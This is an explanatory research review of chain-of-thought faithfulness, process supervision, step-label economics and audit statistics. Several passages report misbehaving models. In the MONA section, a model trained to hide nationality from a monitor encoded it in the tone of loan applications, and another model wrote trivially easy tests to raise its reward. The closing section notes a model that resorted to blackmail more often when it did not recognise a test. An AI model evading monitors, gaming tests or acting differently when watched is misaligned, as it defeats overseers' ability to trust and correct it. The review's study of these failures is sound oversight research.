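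This reply has good support. Pengmei and colleagues' networks always followed two relations for new entities when they wrote the bridge entity, and never did when they left it out. Larger models also have this difficulty. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), hidden two-hop reasoning began to emerge only in the largest models, which had 8 billion parameters and were trained on a trillion tokens. They reached about 50% on perhaps the simplest possible question of this kind, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

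In the maze experiments, networks that wrote a trace first did far better than networks trained only on paths, but a trace about a different maze worked just as well. A model may need the extra tokens but not their content, in which case a reader learns nothing from them about how the model reached the answer.

*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reviews causal tests and finds that answers depend more on the content of the written steps when problems require more computation and when training has targeted reasoning. Larger models without such training tend to bypass their own steps. The same model could therefore rely on the steps it writes for a hard proof but not on those it writes for an easy sum.

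### Editing a step

Several tests can separate these cases:

| Change | Result if the text carries the computation | Why the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the reasoning early and ask for the answer | Accuracy falls | The model may have needed only the extra tokens |
| Replace the steps with irrelevant text of the same length | Accuracy falls | Unfamiliar text may confuse the model |
| Reword the steps without changing their meaning | The answer stays the same | It also stays the same if the model ignores the steps |
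| Change one step to a plausible alternative | The answer changes to match | The model may notice and correct the change |

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes the first kind of test, which measures whether a model needs its reasoning, from the last, which measures whether the reasoning constrains what comes next.

The last test is the most informative because the edit implies a particular new answer. If the model writes that Russ is married to Hay, a researcher can replace "Hay" with a character born in a different city. If the model then names that city, it used the written name. If it still answers "Showing", it found the answer some other way or recovered the right name from the question. Replacing "Hay" with a nonsense word would be less useful, since a wrong answer might only mean that the edit confused the model. The measure of reliance is how often the model gives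 the answer that the edit implies, minus how often it gives that answer without the edit.

The same test would show whether Tsilivis and colleagues' parity networks compute each running bit by updating the previous one. If they do, flipping the tenth running bit in a written 50-bit solution should flip every later bit and the final answer. If they recount the ones instead, the later bits should still be correct.

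If the answer doesn't change after an edit, what the model wrote next shows whether it used the written steps. If it wrote "wait, Russ is married to Hay" and continued from there, it was still working through the text. If it carried on with the altered name and then answered "Showing", it was not relying on what it had written. The swapped-trace maze networks would be a useful check on the method, since edits to their traces shouldn't make the path follow the edited search. Reliance varies with difficulty, so the edited problems need to be as hard as the ones on which people intend to trust the reasoning.

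## Spending a limited supply of step-level checks

It takes a person time to label a step, or to edit one and see whether the answer changes. A model can write thousands of steps while a person reads one, and on some tasks nobody can reliably judge the result. *Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising AI systems when people can check only part of their work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes two ways to train a model for tasks whose results people can't reliably judge. Developers can train it on easier tasks that people can judge and hope that what it learns transfers, or they can break a hard task into parts that people can judge.

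### Supervising the process

In *The spectrum* (2022), Ought, which works on AI for scientific literature reviews, argues for breaking tasks down. Its example is someone who wants to know whether to take iron supplements. A system could clarify the question, search for studies, check each study's population, design and risk of bias, and summarise the ones that pass. People can judge each task without waiting to see what the supplements do. Ought would train a component for each task on human demonstrations or feedback, without adjusting the components to improve the final result.

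This would allow training on tasks where outcomes come too late or not at all, such as forecasts over decades. A system also can't learn to game an outcome measure that its training never uses. But Ought expects constant pressure to train all the components together on the final result, because doing so almost always improves that result. After such training, a component labelled "risk of bias" may compute something else.

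Breaking a task down doesn't determine how the model does each part. The component that rates risk of bias is still a neural network, and it could give the ratings people want by recognising journal names. Human feedback on its ratings is outcome supervision of a smaller task.

### The same step rewards, used differently

Even a reward for every step can produce a process that nobody intended. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trace this problem to the way reinforcement learning assigns credit. Ordinary training credits an action with its own reward and all later ones, so a model can learn an early step whose only purpose is to make a later reward easier to get. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains step *i* only on

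*r*ᵢ(immediate) + *r*ᵢ(approval).

The approval term is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing what happens next. The training is "myopic" because later rewards don't count, so any long-term planning it encourages has to come from the overseer's foresight.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided each case from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, an applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten applications. It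 described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but wrote that an English applicant with the same figures had "very little disposable income".

Farquhar and colleagues then changed the nationality in each application and kept everything else the same. The ordinary model's accuracy fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed at about the best level possible without using nationality. Because only nationality changed, this is good evidence that the two models used different procedures. Both had received the same rewards for the same steps. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary model still hid the information. The difference therefore came mainly from how training used the rewards, rather than from what the monitor checked.

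In another experiment, a model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests. The model's measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. The MONA model had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

MONA's approval of a step must not depend on what actually happens afterward. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the loan model again learned to signal nationality through its tone. This requirement prevents MONA from using labels like those in *Math-Shepherd*, which come from completing a solution and checking its answer and are among the cheapest step labels to obtain.

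### What step-by-step approval may cost

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. They also note that MONA only removes an incentive, so a model could still carry out a longer plan that it had learned to favour elsewhere.

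MONA also discourages some good strategies. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move, known as Move 37, that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who approved only moves that looked good would have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to reduce performance in such cases and don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

The loss could extend to more ordinary work. Suppose a system has spent a week looking for a fault in a large program and proposes to rerun one test with an older version of a library. Given its failed attempts, this may be the best next step, but a supervisor who sees only the proposal can't tell it from many others that sound as reasonable. The system is rewarded only for proposing steps that look good, even if they don't help find the fault. To reward the useful step, the supervisor would have to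 learn much of what the system learned during the week, so a check that should take minutes could take days. The system could explain its proposal, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that explanations can make it easier to win approval for a bad step.

### When a trace is worth its price

If checks are expensive, a developer has to decide how many to buy. In the mixed-data bound of Altabaa and colleagues, an annotated example is worth I/ε plain ones. Adding prices turns this into a purchasing rule. If a plain example costs 1 and an annotated one costs *k*, annotated examples are the better purchase when

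I/ε > *k*.

In the earlier case, each annotated example contributed I = 0.2 towards a total of 11.5 and each plain one contributed ε = 0.01, so one annotated example counted for as much as 20 plain ones did.

| Price of an annotated example | Cost with 1,150 plain examples | Cost with 58 annotated examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,150 | 580 |
| 50 | 1,150 | 2,900 |

If an annotated example costs 10 times as much as a plain one, using annotated examples halves the total cost. If it costs 50 times as much, using them costs two and a half times as much as using plain examples. Mixing the two kinds saves nothing unless there aren't enough examples of the kind that is better value. For instance, if annotated examples cost 50 times as much and only 500 plain ones exist, the buyer should take all 500, which contribute 5.0 of the 11.5 needed, and add 33 annotated ones for the remaining 6.5.

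A stricter accuracy target can change whether plain or annotated examples are the better purchase. For the three-state automata discussed earlier, I is at least 1/8 however small ε is. If I is exactly 1/8, an annotated example is worth 12.5 plain ones at a permitted error of 1% and 125 at 0.1%. If an annotated example costs 50 times as much as a plain one, plain examples are the better purchase at 1% and annotated ones at 0.1%.

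Nobody can calculate I for a large language model, but a developer can estimate the exchange rate from small training runs. In Yi and colleagues' work on questions about pictures, one program replaced about 80 answered questions, so a program would have been worth up to about 80 times the price of an answered question.

### Where plain examples have no value

The purchasing rule assumes that the buyer cares only about right answers. If rival algorithms give the right answer on every available input, no number of plain examples can exclude any of them. At a price of 50 per trace, a buyer following the rule would buy only plain examples and exclude none of these rivals. In the earlier calculation, 17 traces, which would cost 850 at that price, were enough to exclude 1,000 such rivals when half of all traces exposed each one.

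When rival algorithms give different answers to a question, the right answer can substitute for a trace and take less work to provide. In Baines and colleagues' experiment with ships' crews, 164 such answers were enough to make a model abandon the charter it had learned. But someone has to find those questions and know the right answers, which may be the hardest part on tasks that people can't fully judge.

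### Choosing which solutions to label

Random selection wastes labels on solutions that a checker already judges correctly. Lightman and colleagues instead favoured convincing wrong answers, which are solutions that a process reward model rated highly despite a wrong final answer. The model must have misjudged at least one step in each of these. A small reward model scored 1,000 solutions per problem. The most convincing wrong answers made up 80% of the selection, and the rest were the most convincing of the remaining solutions. Lightman and colleagues estimated the 2.6-fold saving by comparing how quickly accuracy rose with the number of labelled solutions under each method.

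The experiment used a large reward model in place of human labellers, so it doesn't show whether people would label convincing mistakes as reliably. The gain appeared to shrink when the selection reached 200 of the 1,000 solutions, perhaps because the selected solutions became less diverse. Retraining the small model between rounds was unstable and gave no further improvement.

This method needs known answers, but Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) select solutions without them in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*. Their process reward model makes several predictions for each step, and they send a solution to the labeller if the predictions disagree or have low confidence at any step up to the first suspected mistake. On 100,000 solutions, training with half the labels gave the same ProcessBench score as training with all of them (67.3), and training with 62.5% gave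 a slightly higher score (68.0).

Duan and colleagues then applied the filter to more than a million further solutions and reached a score of 75.0. They estimate that their labels cost 6% as much as those for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scored 1.5 points lower. But the filter kept about 60% of the solutions, so most of that saving must have come from other differences, such as a cheaper way of labelling each solution. The two controlled comparisons suggest that good selection reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of two or three.

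In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) had their checker judge each solution several times, and human experts labelled the solutions on which its verdicts varied most. After several rounds and about 40,000 expert annotations, the 32-billion-parameter checker scored 83.1 at detecting whether a solution contained a mistake, compared with 76.3 for the much larger Qwen3-Max-Preview. It scored 74.7 at finding the exact step with the mistake, only 3.6 points more than the model it started from. These scores come from the paper's own test set, and on ProcessBench several larger models were better at finding the exact step. Each round also added more data, so the scores don't isolate the effect of choosing uncertain cases.

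Selecting which solutions to use can reduce training time as well as the number of labels needed. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) ranks solutions by their existing labels, which makes the training set smaller but doesn't reduce the labelling.

### Letting models write the labels

Models can do much of the labelling if people check some of it. Wu and colleagues had experts mark only the first mistake in each solution and explain it briefly. Models then wrote detailed checks of the same solutions, and the team kept the ones that put the mistake where the experts had. This gave them more than 80,000 detailed checks for training, about two for each expert annotation.

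They also made the experts' work easier by having DeepSeek-V3 first summarise each solution, leaving out false starts and repeated calculations. This is a sensible way to check whether an argument is valid, but it is less suitable for finding out how a model reached its answer, because the expert reads another model's account of the reasoning. A false start that the summary omits could be where the original model copied a hint or guessed.

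Automatic labeling can also take less computation when the final answer is known. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) scores a step by how much it raises a model's probability for the right answer relative to a wrong one. This took over 80% less time and computation than generating continuations from each step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* notes that continuation-based labels also depend heavily on which model writes the continuations, so labels made with one model may not suit another.

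Human checks can improve such labels. Suppose a model labels 10,000 steps and gets 800 wrong. A second labelling method disagrees with it on 2,000 steps, which include 600 of the mistakes. If people correctly relabel those 2,000 steps, a fifth of the total, the error rate falls from 8% to 2%. Both methods make the remaining 200 mistakes, so these may well follow a pattern that the trained model can learn.

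### Labelling easy problems and hoping for transfer

People can check easy problems more cheaply and reliably than hard ones. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested how well supervision on easy problems generalizes to hard ones. They divided the MATH problems into easy (difficulty levels 1 to 3) and hard (levels 4 and 5), and used human supervision only for the easy ones.

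Process reward models trained this way still helped choose among solutions to hard problems. A 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on a test set covering all five levels when a reward model helped select from 1,024 solutions per problem. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 34.0% after reinforcement learning with such a reward. In some comparisons, this kind of training beat fine-tuning and final-answer rewards that used problems of every level. Sun and colleagues suggest that judging a solution is easier than producing one, so the ability to check solutions extends to harder problems than the ability to produce them.

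Transfer may be weaker for the model that writes the solutions. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, 2025) ranked the questions in six datasets by how well thousands of language models had answered them. They divided each dataset into ten difficulty levels, fine-tuned models on one level and tested them on the others. The benefit was usually greatest at neighbouring levels and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. Sometimes the model did worse than before fine-tuning. These experiments didn't involve reward models, so they don't contradict Sun and colleagues' main result.

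Kordi and colleagues also found that the problems people consider hard often differ from those that are hard for models. In MATH, the number of reasoning steps had almost no correlation with difficulty for models (−0.08), although in GSM8K the correlation was 0.49. A developer who labels the problems that people find easy may therefore be relying on the model to generalize across a larger or smaller gap in difficulty than it seems.

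The training method and the form of the problem matter too. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on easy problems improved results on harder ones with every method tested except plain fine-tuning. Transfer to a different representation of the same procedure was harder.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that we can't directly measure transfer to the hard task if nobody can judge performance on it. It may therefore be worth paying experts to work through a few hard cases in full. Different algorithms can also look the same on easy problems, as the two parity procedures do on short strings, and labelling more easy problems would not help.

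### Keeping some checks for an audit

A developer can't use the same labels both to train a model and to measure what the training achieved. Labels chosen for uncertainty are especially misleading as a sample, because they overrepresent difficult cases and can miss mistakes the checker makes confidently. Wu and colleagues included a small proportion of confident cases for this reason. To find out whether training changed the procedure, a developer needs to reserve some checks for a random sample of the finished model's work.

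Correct final answers are not enough for this purpose. Wu and colleagues ran their checker on a widely used dataset whose solutions had been screened only on the final answer, and estimated that 7.0% of the solutions contained flawed reasoning. Even when the reasoning is valid, it may not be what produced the answer. It would be more informative to change one written step and see whether the answer changes to match, or to change a fact that should be irrelevant, as Farquhar and colleagues did with nationality, and see whether the answer changes.

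Suppose the model fails such checks at a true rate *q*. The chance that *n* independent checks find no failure is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Checks with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
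| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Thirty clean checks are weak evidence. If 7% of solutions were flawed, 30 checks would find no flaws 11% of the time, while 300 checks would almost always find at least one. If all 300 checks are clean, the upper bound on the true flaw rate is about 1%, and a single flaw raises it to about 1.6%. These bounds assume that a check always detects a flaw. If reviewers miss 40% of flaws, the bound from 300 clean checks is about 1.7%.

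In Duan and colleagues' experiment, well-chosen labels were as useful as twice as many random ones. If that held for human labels, a team with 1,000 expert checks could use 700 for training and 300 for an audit and lose little. The audit should come last, because if the team retrains after every failed audit, a model will eventually pass by luck. A model with a 1% failure rate passes a 300-check audit about 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one of 14 such models passes is about 50%.

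The checks must also be independent. Checking 300 versions of one problem may reveal little more than checking one. A random sample can also miss a rare kind of input, even if the model always fails on it. If that kind makes up 0.5% of inputs, a random sample of 300 will include none of it 22% of the time. Any kind of input that matters a great deal needs its own sample.

No number of checks on familiar inputs can bound how often a model fails on unfamiliar ones. Shaw and colleagues' counting networks, for example, could pass 300 checks on 20-bit strings and still fail on strings with more ones. Auditors can test inputs on which known rival algorithms disagree, but the result covers only the kinds of input they thought to include.

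The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way during the audit as in ordinary use. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, resorted to blackmail more often when researchers suppressed its internal signs of being tested. For such a model, 300 or even 3,000 clean tests would set a bound only on its behaviour when it recognises a test. Auditors can reduce the problem by replaying real tasks with one fact changed, as long as the change doesn't make the task look like a test.
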